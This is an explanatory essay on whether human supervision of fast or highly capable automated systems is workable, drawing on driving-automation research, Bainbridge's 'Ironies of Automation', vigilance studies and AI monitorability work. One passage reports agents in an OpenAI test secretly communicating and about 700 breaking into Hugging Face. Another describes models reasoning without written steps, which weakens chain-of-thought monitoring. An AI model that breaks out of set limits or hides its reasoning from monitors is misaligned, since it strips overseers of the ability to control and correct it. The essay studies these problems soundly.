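# Human supervision of automated systems: whether it is a fiction, and who bears the responsibility

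## The argument that supervision is a fiction, and the terms it uses

Supervision means watching a machine do a task, noticing its errors and correcting them in time. The usual legal term is "human oversight". Supervisors include operators in chemical plants and power stations, pilots, clinicians using diagnostic software, drivers of cars that steer themselves, and office staff using AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little instruction). In each case an employer, a manufacturer or a law makes a person responsible for watching the machine and for what it does. Critics argue that nobody can do this job where the machine is faster or better informed than the person, and that assigning it to someone determines who is blamed without reducing the danger.

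Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, describes a video that the carmaker Tesla posted in July 2026 about Lois, a 93-year-old from San Diego. She visits family and runs errands in a car with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), software that steers, changes lanes and makes turns. Tesla says on its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page that the software has seven times fewer collisions, and that drivers are responsible for the car's speed and control at all times. The owner's manual, in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, requires drivers to watch the road even when the car's attention monitor gives no warning. If the company's figures are right, the car is the safer driver, but Lois has to catch its mistakes. Brian White, an injury lawyer whom Osmonbekov interviewed, pointed out that slow reactions or failing sight may draw a person to the software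 but also make that person a poor backup for it.

There is reason to doubt that "if". Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) summarises a Reuters investigation into a related claim by Tesla executives, that the software is up to ten times safer than a human driver. Reuters found that the company had compared crashes severe enough to fire an airbag with all US crashes, including minor ones, and its fairly new cars with a much older national fleet. Better counting would not solve a second problem. Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with the software on, against one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, but as The Next Web notes, the first figure describes a car with an attentive person at the wheel. It therefore measures the software and the driver together, and would look the same whether the software were superb and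 the drivers idle, or the software were mediocre and the drivers were catching many of its errors. US regulators are investigating crashes in which cars running the software went through red lights, including whether the driver had enough time to respond.

### From control by hand to supervisory control

The engineer Thomas Sheridan and colleagues call Lois's position supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, traces how it came about. After the Second World War, specialists in human factors worked on displays and knobs. They then began to treat the person and the machine as one loop, in which the person sees an error, corrects it, sees the result and corrects again. Computers took over that loop. Under supervisory control, people set a computer's starting conditions,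 adjust it now and then and receive reports from it, while the computer reads the sensors and moves the valves or control surfaces itself. The term is based on an analogy with an office, where a manager gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries.

Supervisory control grew out of work on remote manipulation. An operator on Earth who steers a machine on the Moon has to move it, wait for the picture, and move it again. A National Academies volume describes how researchers in the 1960s got around this delay by giving the distant machine a goal and letting it manage the details. They found the arrangement useful even without a delay, wherever the machine had to react faster than a distant operator could. So from the start, engineers chose supervisory control partly because people were too slow to control the machine directly.

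Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors. Planning and learning can usually wait, but monitoring and intervening happen under time pressure. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) identifies monitoring and intervening as the two jobs left to the operator of an automated plant, who must watch that the machine is working properly and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it is not.

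According to the workshop paper, a supervisor cannot be aware of all events in a complex system at once, and may be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with full access to the information. The system was meant to compensate by raising alerts and showing the likely results of each option. The supervisor would check selectively, as a good manager oversees staff without redoing their work. Much of the later dispute is about whether a safety rule requires this selective supervision or a supervisor who will catch every error.

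For cars, the usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sets out six levels:

- **Level 0:** the driver does all the driving, perhaps with warnings from the car.
- **Level 1:** the car handles steering or speed, and the driver does the rest.
- **Level 2 (partial driving automation):** the car handles both, and the driver must watch the road throughout.
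- **Level 3:** the driver may attend to something else, but must take over when the car asks.
- **Level 4:** the car drives itself under set conditions, without needing a person to rescue it.
- **Level 5:** the car drives itself everywhere.

The levels rank cars by how driving duties are divided between the person and the system, rather than by how well the system drives, so a Level 2 car may drive better than a Level 3 car on the same road. Some Tesla owners let the software do nearly all their driving, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), but it remains at Level 2.

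### The argument in six premises

Few authors set out the full argument, and it is easier to test in pieces. In what follows, a system "outpaces" its supervisor if it works faster, makes more decisions, or uses more information and skill to make them.

1. People use the machine because it is faster or better at the task than the person.
2. To supervise the machine is to notice its errors and correct them in time.
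3. A person cannot do this for a machine that outpaces them.
4. It is unfair to hold anyone responsible for what they cannot do.
5. So naming a supervisor moves blame without lowering risk.
6. So the effort should go into more reliable machines.

The third premise is the oldest in print. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave the example of a driver who sees danger and reacts, but whose car may already have hit the wall by then. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) added that people might in principle be able to work out what any of their machines is doing, but not until long after it has finished the task, when even sound criticism would be useless.

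An automated system can outpace a person through volume as well as speed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reviewer who rules on three hundred proposals a day from an AI system. Over an eight-hour shift with no breaks, that leaves about a minute and a half for each, though any one of them might be easy to judge with an hour and the right files. The book concludes that anyone whose design relies on such a reviewer "has designed for blame rather than for control", and it calls the reviewer a "moral crumple zone", a term borrowed from Madeleine Clare Elish. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a computer science paper, similarly argues that arrangements that place a person inside an automated decision often fail for reasons outside that person's control, and that the law should avoid making a scapegoat of them.

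*Supervising autonomous cars on autopilot*, a 2013 essay, comes closest to making the whole argument in one place. It was written while legislators were deciding what to require of drivers in automated cars. The essay acknowledged that keeping the driver as supervisor was the easiest legal solution, because someone would then be answerable for what the software did, but it called such supervision "neither necessary nor possible". It argued that a normal person stops paying attention after many uneventful miles, and that no ordinary driver could memorise which situations an advanced system can and cannot handle. Supervision was also unnecessary, because a car able to drive for long stretches must in any case detect when it cannot handle a situation, and can then ask for help. The essay added that road crashes kill more than a million people a year, so delaying automated cars would lead to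 more deaths, and that a supervision requirement excludes people who cannot drive, including some elderly people. Thirteen years later, Tesla is offering older drivers a system that still requires supervision.

Set out this way, the argument has gaps that are easy to miss in its conclusion. The first premise compares the machine with the person, but a supervised system includes both. Sheridan, in *Automation*, held that people and machines working together do better than either alone. If that is true of a given system, a supervisor can be worth having even when the machine outperforms them. The fifth premise joins two claims that need separate evidence. The claim that a supervisor leaves the risk unchanged would follow from the third premise if that premise held without exception. The claim that the supervisor then gets the blame is about how courts, employers and newspapers behave, so facts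 about reaction times cannot establish it. The last step assumes that engineers can make the machine reliable enough to run unsupervised, and that nobody could change the supervisor's job instead.

### What "fiction" means

A supervisory role is a fiction when it exists only on paper. The idea is more common in this literature than the word. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium platform, uses the word for human review that cannot keep pace with the systems under review. It alleges that everyone who could expose the fiction profits from keeping it. The post is a polemic and offers little evidence about motives. More careful authors use other terms. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), for instance, warns that oversight can become "a mere formality".

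Neglecting a duty to supervise differs from having a fictional one, which the person could not have fulfilled. SAE International defines a driver's role by what the design expects of the driver, regardless of what the driver does, so someone who stops watching the road is neglecting the role but still has it. That rule is sensible for a taxonomy, but it gives the same label to a driver who could have watched and chose to read messages as to one who watched attentively and had no chance of stopping the crash. Only the second driver's role is fictional, and the phrase "the driver failed to intervene" in an accident report could describe either driver.

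Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets Article 14 as requiring more than a person's presence. The paper cites draft Commission guidelines under which a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who is unable in practice to overturn its output. An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest objects that such laws demand oversight while presuming that the overseer has the attention and technical insight to provide it. Both can be right, because a statute can require that the supervisor be able to override the machine without specifying how to find out whether a particular supervisor can.

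### Difficult, impossible, incoherent

Writers on this subject often slide between three claims that call for different evidence.

The claim that supervision is *difficult* means that people do it badly, missing errors or noticing them late. Experiments can measure how often this happens. Supervisors can still be useful even if the claim is true. Someone who catches one dangerous error in three removes a third of the danger, provided that their own mistakes do not add it back. Training, rest and better displays may increase the share of errors that supervisors catch.

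Supervision is *impossible* when nobody, however skilled and alert, could notice and correct the error in the time available. This is a claim about a particular machine doing a particular task, and the evidence for it is how quickly the failure does harm compared with how quickly a person can act. *Human-controllable AI* makes the claim about systems that run faster than human reactions. It adds that designers could slow such a system down, or narrow what it decides, until a person could follow it, though the system would lose some of its value. Supervising such a system is therefore impossible partly because of how its designers chose to build it.

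The claim that it is *incoherent* to assign responsibility for supervision is a moral or legal one, so experiments alone cannot establish it. It means that a duty nobody can carry out is not a duty. Inferring this from the impossibility of supervision requires the fourth premise, and whether that premise holds depends on what "responsible" means, since the law sometimes makes people pay for harm they could not have prevented.

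The 2013 essay shows how easy it is to confuse the claims. It concludes that supervising a car is impossible, but its evidence, that the human brain "is not good at routine supervision tasks", shows only that supervision is difficult. It then grants that airline pilots supervise their autopilots tolerably well, because they train continually for the task, work under rules designed to keep them alert, and seldom face emergencies that leave them only a split second to respond. This comparison is a good reason to doubt that ordinary drivers can supervise a car, but also a reason to doubt that all supervision is a fiction. It suggests examining how much time, training and information the supervisor of each system has.

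### The main positions

Some people want to replace the supervisor with machines that handle their own failures, so that nobody has to watch them. The 2013 essay argues for this.

Those who want to keep people in control think a person should keep doing part of the task until a machine can do all of it. In *Thematic Issue*, Stanton reports that several of the twelve human-factors scientists interviewed for a study of automated driving held this view. One reason for it, according to a National Academies study of air traffic control, is that no complex system can be guaranteed never to fail, and automation was especially poor at detecting its own failures. The 2013 essay took it for granted that cars could detect theirs.

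Those who want to redesign the work accept much of the criticism of current supervision but reject the conclusion that it should be abandoned. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) observes that developers of AI agents rarely ask whether anyone could oversee their systems, and that they leave nearly all the oversight to users, who get instructions to "double-check" but almost no means of doing so. The paper argues that developers should give the overseer's needs the same importance as the agent's capability. *The oversight paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026) recommends that regulators require a demonstrated ability to override the system and regular practice at working without it.

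## Whether a person can check a machine that is faster or knows more

The argument's third premise is that nobody can notice and correct the errors of a machine that outpaces them. Tired or bored supervisors miss many errors that a rested one might catch, so a fair test of the premise assumes a supervisor who never looks away. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the best-known reason to think that even this supervisor would fail.

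### Bainbridge's impossible task

Bainbridge wrote in 1983 about chemical plants and similar process industries, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument has four steps:

1. If engineers can specify a decision fully, a computer can make it faster than an operator can, taking more dimensions into account and using more exact criteria.
2. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules.
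3. The operator can only judge the computer's decisions from a higher level, by asking whether they look acceptable.
4. But if the plant uses the computer because human judgement was inadequate for these decisions, the operator's sense of what is acceptable is inadequate too. When the two disagree, which should the plant believe?

She concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

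The second step rules out checking the computer by redoing its work, but not other ways of checking. An operator who sees a tank about to overflow knows that something is wrong without recalculating the valve settings. The fourth step depends on why the plant bought the computer. Companies also automate work that people do well, because wages are high or the work is dull, and an operator in such a plant may judge the results well. Even people who are too poor at a task to do it themselves may recognise a bad result. Bainbridge's conclusion therefore holds only for some tasks.

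Her other points apply more widely. One is that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank starts to leak, a controller that holds the level steady will gradually open the inlet valve further. The level on the display does not move until the valve is fully open, so even an attentive operator who watches only the level will not notice the leak before then, and by that time it may be beyond control.

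Supervising a machine also erodes the skills a person needs to take over from it. Experienced process operators move a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again. That person takes over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. An operator whose first actions are clumsy also cannot easily tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or just responding to those actions.

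Knowledge of the process decays in a similar way, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they do not retain classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The same concern applies to any occupation where newcomers start as supervisors.

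Even a skilled operator needs time to understand what a plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants sometimes came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They used the time to take in the current readings and to work out predictions and decisions they would need later. An operator who must take over from a computer immediately has to act on very little information.

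Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people follow a process better when they control it. Wickens and Kessel found that people detected failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring an automated one, according to a 2017 tribute to Bainbridge by Barry Strauch, a retired US accident investigator. That result fits Bainbridge's account, but it would also appear if the people monitoring had paid less attention.

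### When the machine is too fast

A machine outpaces its supervisor in speed if harm comes before the supervisor can correct the error. The supervisor has to detect that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do and act. Researchers on automated driving call the time available for all of this the time budget. Supervision is possible only if

detection + diagnosis + decision + action ≤ time budget.

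The time available to respond varies widely from one failure to another. Bainbridge thought operators could shut a plant down by hand if it could safely keep running for several minutes while they worked out what was happening, but failures lasting a few seconds needed an automatic response. Cars fall between these cases, and researchers have timed drivers in detail.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. In a typical study, the car drives itself until a hazard appears or the car signals the participant to take over, and the researchers time how long the participant takes to brake, steer or press a button. In that time the participant has to notice the hazard or signal, understand it, choose a response, return hands and feet to the controls,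 and use them. The studies' 520 average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45. A car at 70 mph travels about 85 metres in 2.72 seconds.

The design of the experiment explains much of the spread. In one study, participants had only to brake when they saw a conspicuous red stop sign, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. In another they had a sixty-second countdown, and used about twenty seconds of it. Some of the studies compared two conditions directly, which gives a better idea of what makes people slow:

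| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | +1.19 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request to take over instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Audible request instead of a visual one | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and audible requests come from five studies or fewer. The effect of the time budget suggests that people take longer partly because they have more time, so a long takeover time does not prove that the driver was unable to act sooner.

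The same caution applies to a much-quoted experiment by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*. Twenty-six people in a simulator handed control to the car and took it back when prompted, in situations with no emergency. They monitored the system on one drive and read a newspaper on another. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the simulated speed was 70 mph and drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. At that speed, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. But nobody was hurrying the drivers, and they were slower and more variable when reading, so 25.7 seconds is a poor estimate of what an attentive person needs in a crisis.

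The experiment is better evidence of how much people differ. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) recommends that designers consider the whole range of times instead of the average alone. A car that allows only the average time gives too little to every driver who is slower than average. Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the analysis of the 129 studies uses averages, so some individuals may have taken much longer, and that it covers how quickly people took over but not how well. An earlier review of eleven studies, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found that drivers who were given more time took over later but did it better.

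A larger problem with using these studies to judge supervision is that most of the data come from drivers who had help that a supervisor may not get. In 486 of the 520 averages, the car asked the driver to take over. A supervisor has to notice errors, including many that the machine has not detected and so cannot warn about. Only 62 of the averages came from Level 2 automation, where the driver's job is to watch the road. Requests shorten takeover time considerably, although estimates differ. Zhang and colleagues put the saving at about half a second, whereas *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving at SAE Levels 2 and 3 to manual control*, which covers 51 studies, associates requests with a 65 per cent reduction.

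An unannounced error also leaves the supervisor unsure when to start reacting. Suppose a car is approaching a red light at 40 mph. To stop at the line, it must start braking about 53 metres away if it brakes gently (3 metres per second squared), or about 23 metres away if it brakes hard (7 metres per second squared). Before the 53-metre point the supervisor has no evidence of an error, because a car that has failed to detect the light looks the same as one that is about to brake. The car covers the 30 metres between these two points in 1.7 seconds, after which even hard braking comes too late. The average for Level 2 conditions in the 129 studies was 2.14 seconds.

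A driver who was ready for this particular failure might brake in time, as the people braking for the stop sign did in under a second, but one who first had to work out what the car was doing probably would not. The driver can gain time by braking early, but will then often brake when the car would have stopped anyway, and someone who does that at every light is more or less driving the car. US regulators face this problem when they ask whether drivers had time to respond before their cars ran red lights.

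Writing to a mailing list for safety engineers, Michael Jackson observed in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (2018) that drivers don't become aware of a traffic situation instantly, because their awareness depends on things they saw earlier. A driver who has watched a cyclist start to push her bike across the opposite carriageway is ready for her to keep coming. Jackson also described a driver who set cruise control and rested both feet flat on the floor. When a red light appeared, the driver pressed the clutch instead of the brake and hit a stationary car. Jackson thought that overseeing a self-driving car was harder than teaching a learner in a dual-control car, because the instructor can at least tell the learner to slow down.

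The premise that a person cannot check a faster machine is true for fast failures, when even full attention may not be enough, but false for slow ones, such as a car that has taken the wrong exit. The same person can therefore supervise only some of what a car does.

### When there is too much to check

A supervisor may have enough time to check any one decision but far too little to check them all. Suppose ten AI agents each take 60 actions an hour, and checking an action takes 30 seconds. Checking all 600 actions from one hour would take five hours. A supervisor who never pauses can check 120 actions an hour, a fifth of the total.

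Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, estimates that a person can stay in the loop with "perhaps fewer than ten" agents. On the figures above, that is optimistic, because nine agents would leave less than seven seconds for each check. Even ten is far below the number of agents that companies now run. Davenport mentions a test by OpenAI with 1,200 agents and a mathematics project with about 10,000, which at the same rates would need 600 and 5,000 people checking continuously.

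Hiring more supervisors can solve a problem of volume, at least in principle, but not one of speed, because it doesn't make any of them react faster. A company can hire five supervisors for its ten agents, though it may not want to, because their wages could exceed what the agents save. When it assigns one person to do the work of five, the job is impossible because of the company's staffing rather than human limits in general.

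The alternative is to check a sample. If the supervisor examines a random fifth of the actions and judges each one correctly, a single disastrous action, such as deleting a database, has an 80 per cent chance of getting through. A mistake that the agents repeat twenty times has only about a 1 per cent chance of escaping every check, so sampling is much better at finding repeated mistakes than at preventing a single disaster.

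### When the machine knows more

Time and staff do not help a supervisor who knows less than the machine. Suppose a program that reads medical scans chooses between two diagnoses and is right in 95 cases out of 100. A doctor looking at the same scans is right in 80, and their mistakes are independent. On average, they will disagree in 23 cases, and the program will be right in 19 of those.

Accuracy falls from 95 per cent to 80 if the doctor overrules the program whenever they disagree, and stays at 95 if the doctor always defers. To improve on the program, the doctor has to tell the 4 disagreements where the doctor is right from the 19 where the program is right. This is a numerical example of Bainbridge's question about whose decision to accept. The doctor's confidence may help, if the doctor tends to be surer when right. In practice, their mistakes are also likely to overlap, since a blurred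 scan is hard for both, and that leaves fewer errors for the doctor to catch.

A doctor who is worse than the program on average can still correct it when the doctor has information that the program lacks. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient's past operation left a scar that looks like a tumour has a good reason to overrule the program. *Human-controllable AI* says that a diagnostic tool must let a physician who disputes its conclusion change the result, and must put the change into effect. This power is useful when the physician has independent grounds for using it, but otherwise it may do harm.

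A supervisor can also look for evidence of how the machine reached its answer. Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Even a reader who couldn't solve the original problem may find a false assumption there, or a plan to do something nobody authorised. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, treats this text as one of several kinds of evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and any other available evidence.

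That evidence is shrinking. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. One test measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model could solve without writing down any working. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. The best earlier model had managed problems that would take about 6 minutes.

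In research at OpenAI, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when basic training has made them better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, although they describe their measures as imperfect proxies for monitorability.

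The mathematics test shows how much a model can work out without writing, but not how often models leave important reasoning unwritten in ordinary use. When a model could do very little without writing, a harmless-looking chain of thought was fair evidence that it had not worked out anything complicated and harmful. That evidence is now weaker, because a model that can do 40 minutes' worth of a student's work without a written step may have reasoned at length about something the text does not mention. The supervisor then has to rely on the model's actions and whatever they can find out independently.

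### Checking an answer without being able to find it

The most familiar reply to Bainbridge is that checking is often easier than solving. A hard sudoku may take half an hour to complete, but anyone can check a finished one in a couple of minutes. The checker confirms that the printed clues are unchanged and that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. This doesn't require knowing how the solver found the answer, so a person who could never have solved the puzzle can be certain that the solution is right.

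A person can rely on some very advanced work without being able to do it, because a computer program can check it. For example, mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that someone has announced a Lean proof, made with the AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859.

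This reply addresses the problem that the machine knows more than the person, provided the task has a clear test of success. If the test is quick, it also helps when there are many results to check. It helps little with speed, because some decisions, such as those of a car approaching a junction, must be made before a person has time to check them.

For many tasks, checking an answer takes about as much work and skill as producing it. If an AI system summarises a thousand pages of evidence for a lawyer, the lawyer can easily check that each statement matches the page it came from, but may have to read all thousand pages to find out whether the summary omits something important. Similarly, when software marks a scan as clear, a doctor can only confirm that there is no tumour by looking for one.

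The Lean example is also awkward for anyone using it to defend human supervision, because the checker is a program. Bainbridge saw the same problem in process plants. Engineers had proposed to help operators by displaying the correct range for each variable, and she replied that if the computer could generate those values, it could also do the monitoring and sound the alarm. A rule clear enough for a person to apply easily is usually clear enough to automate. The person still has to decide whether it is the right rule. For a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, someone has to confirm that the statement the computer checked is the hypothesis itself and not an easier statement that resembles it. This takes skill, but the person can do it once and without hurrying.

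### Judging goals and limits

Another reply is that supervisors do not need to examine individual decisions. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu propose that people define what an AI system is for and keep the final say over crucial choices. People can leave routine tasks such as data entry to the system, but in high-risk tasks such as controlling a surgical robot, the system should only assist a person who decides.

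This mainly helps with volume. If only 30 of the 600 actions in the earlier example could do serious harm, the supervisor has two minutes for each of them instead of six seconds. It also helps with speed when a machine enforces the limit. A person can decide in advance that a car must never exceed 60 mph, and the car can apply that rule in a millisecond. Setting a limit also usually takes less knowledge than making the decisions within it. A finance director who doesn't know enough to choose between two suppliers can still forbid any purchase over £10,000.

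A supervisor who relies on limits still needs a way to detect when they are breached. The people running the OpenAI test that Davenport describes had set sensible limits. The 1,200 agents were meant to work individually inside a closed exercise, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged some 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. One person reading that traffic at 30 seconds an item would need more than 580 hours, so detecting a breach among this many agents will have to be largely automatic.

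Setting goals and limits is also a different job from supervision as the argument's second premise defines it. Doing it well reduces the number and severity of errors, and it may be the better use of a person, but it does not enable that person to catch the errors that still occur. An employer who has a supervisor set goals and limits, then holds them responsible for catching errors, has not answered Bainbridge's objection.

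### Slowing the machine down

Bainbridge's own solution was that if an operator must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must make them at a rate the operator can follow, using methods and criteria the operator can understand, even if others would be technically more efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace its decisions back to the point where the disagreement began.

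Her first condition, a slower rate, addresses speed and volume. One supervisor could check the ten agents if each took 12 actions an hour instead of 60, but this would cut their output by four-fifths. An extra hour with the same scans, however, might not make the doctor as accurate as the program. The second condition addresses this problem, because a doctor can check a program's reasoning if it uses steps the doctor recognises. Such a program may also be less accurate, if the program's advantage came from patterns that no doctor uses.

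People also cannot always choose the pace. An AI agent can wait for approval before it sends an email, and usually this only causes a delay. A car can slow down, but the traffic around it may not, and an aircraft cannot stop in the air while the crew considers a decision.

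## Whether people stay watchful over a machine that rarely fails

Many failures happen slowly enough for a person to correct them, and many errors are obvious to anyone who looks. In these cases, supervision depends on whether the supervisor keeps looking through the hours or months when nothing goes wrong. Attention can fail in three ways that are easy to confuse.

The vigilance decrement is a fall in people's detection of rare signals the longer they keep watch. A guard watching security screens may miss an intruder in the second hour whom they would have spotted in the first ten minutes. Automation complacency means checking a machine less because it has been working well. A driver whose car has stopped at every red light for a month may look at the map instead of checking the lights, even at the start of a trip. Automation bias means following a machine's output when other available evidence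 shows it to be wrong. A doctor may notice a suspicious shadow on a scan but report the scan as clear because the software found nothing.

These failures need different remedies. A break would restore the guard's attention but would not make the driver trust the car any less. A camera that tracks people's eyes could detect the driver's inattention but not the doctor's error, because the doctor looked in the right place.

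### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more and more submarines as a patrol went on, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes the test Mackworth devised. A pointer moved around a blank white face, one step every second, and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Participants had to report each double step. There were 12 in 20 minutes, or about one step in a hundred. Some watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between.

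Participants missed more double steps after the first half-hour and did not improve during the rest of the watch. Those who took a break recovered completely. Shalev calls the decline drastic, but *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review, puts it at about 10 per cent after half an hour, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. The review also reports that in later experiments with many kinds of task, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

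Mackworth told one group that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should then expect more signals, but the warning made no difference. Another group received a telephone message after an hour encouraging them to try harder, and improved sharply. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, class the call, like rest breaks, as an interruption, and report that feedback on performance also reduced or removed the decline in vigilance. If the improvement came from the interruption, a manual that tells drivers to stay alert will help less than something that breaks the monotony.

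Psychologists still disagree about what declines. They study the question with signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for missing a signal. One is low sensitivity, when signals and ordinary events look alike to the observer. The theory measures sensitivity as the distance between the average impressions the two make, divided by the spread of those impressions. The other is a strict criterion, when the observer can tell the difference but wants more evidence before reporting anything. Klein and Feltmate describe decades of conflicting results and add a third possibility, that the observer stops attending for a while.

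A strict criterion can be quite rational. Suppose a share *p* of all events are signals, and an observer wants to make as few mistakes as possible. The observer should report a signal only if the evidence is at least this many times likelier to come from a signal than from an ordinary event:

(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

The threshold for reporting a signal rises from 1 when half the events are signals to 99 when one in a hundred is. Someone who learns during a watch that signals are rare will therefore become more reluctant to report them, even if they are not bored or tired. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that this explains much of the vigilance decrement.

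This reluctance is a mistake only if a miss is worse than a false alarm, as it usually is in supervision. The threshold should then be multiplied by the harm from a false alarm and divided by the harm from a miss. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, the threshold for the rare signal falls back to 1. Employers can raise the threshold when they should lower it, because an operator who is reprimanded for every needless shutdown has a good reason to wait for more evidence.

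A common objection to the clock experiments is that hardly any job is so dull, and it has some support. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decrement, although they missed signals throughout. Half an hour is therefore not a fixed limit on human attention. In other experiments, however, watching several displays made the decrement worse.

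How closely Mackworth's clock test resembles driving depends on the traffic. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, count driving down a long, nearly empty highway as a vigilance task, but not driving through rush-hour traffic, which keeps the driver busy. The test was also easier than real supervision in one respect, because participants had a signal to report every 100 seconds on average, while someone supervising a reliable machine may wait months for one.

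### Missing what is rare

People miss rare things even when they can look for as long as they like. Breast screening is a well-known case. The images stay on the screen until the reader moves on, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports a study in which 141 people searched displays for a target. They found 58 per cent of the targets when half the displays contained one, but only 40 per cent when a tenth did. False alarms also fell, from 2 per cent of the empty displays to 0.4 per cent, so part of the change came from people needing stronger evidence before they reported a target. People also search less when targets are rare. In studies of X-ray baggage screening, they look at fewer objects in each image, according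 to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

Experience does not remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists trained radiologists and US airport screeners among those affected, and calls the effect stubborn. Danger does not remove it either, as the title of *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* states.

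People also respond more slowly when hazards are rarer. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants watching road scenes took an average of 0.28 seconds to respond to hazards in an experiment where every scene contained one, and 1.67 seconds in an experiment where half did. The two experiments differed in other ways, so expectation may not explain the whole gap. Still, a delay of that size would use up most of the 1.7 seconds available to the driver in the earlier red-light example. The hazard would also be rarer than in either experiment, since a car that sometimes runs red lights does so at far fewer than half of them.

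### What a good record does to checking

People become complacent about a machine only once it has a track record. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system dealt with engine faults, and they had to catch any faults it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system caught about a third of its failures, while the others caught about four-fifths.

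A less often quoted result from the same research is that participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the system was. Complacency in this experiment therefore came partly from dividing attention. People with three tasks took time away from the one that seemed to need them least, which was sensible as long as the automation worked. A driver supervising a car has, in principle, only that one task, but a phone or a navigation screen easily becomes a second.

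People do not give even a less reliable machine their full attention. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. It also notes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners.

Supervisors of very reliable systems see almost no failures, so experience does little to teach them to expect one. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* discusses systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use, whose operators tend to underestimate the chance of an error. A pilot who flew 1,000 hours a year for thirty years would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of encountering such a failure.

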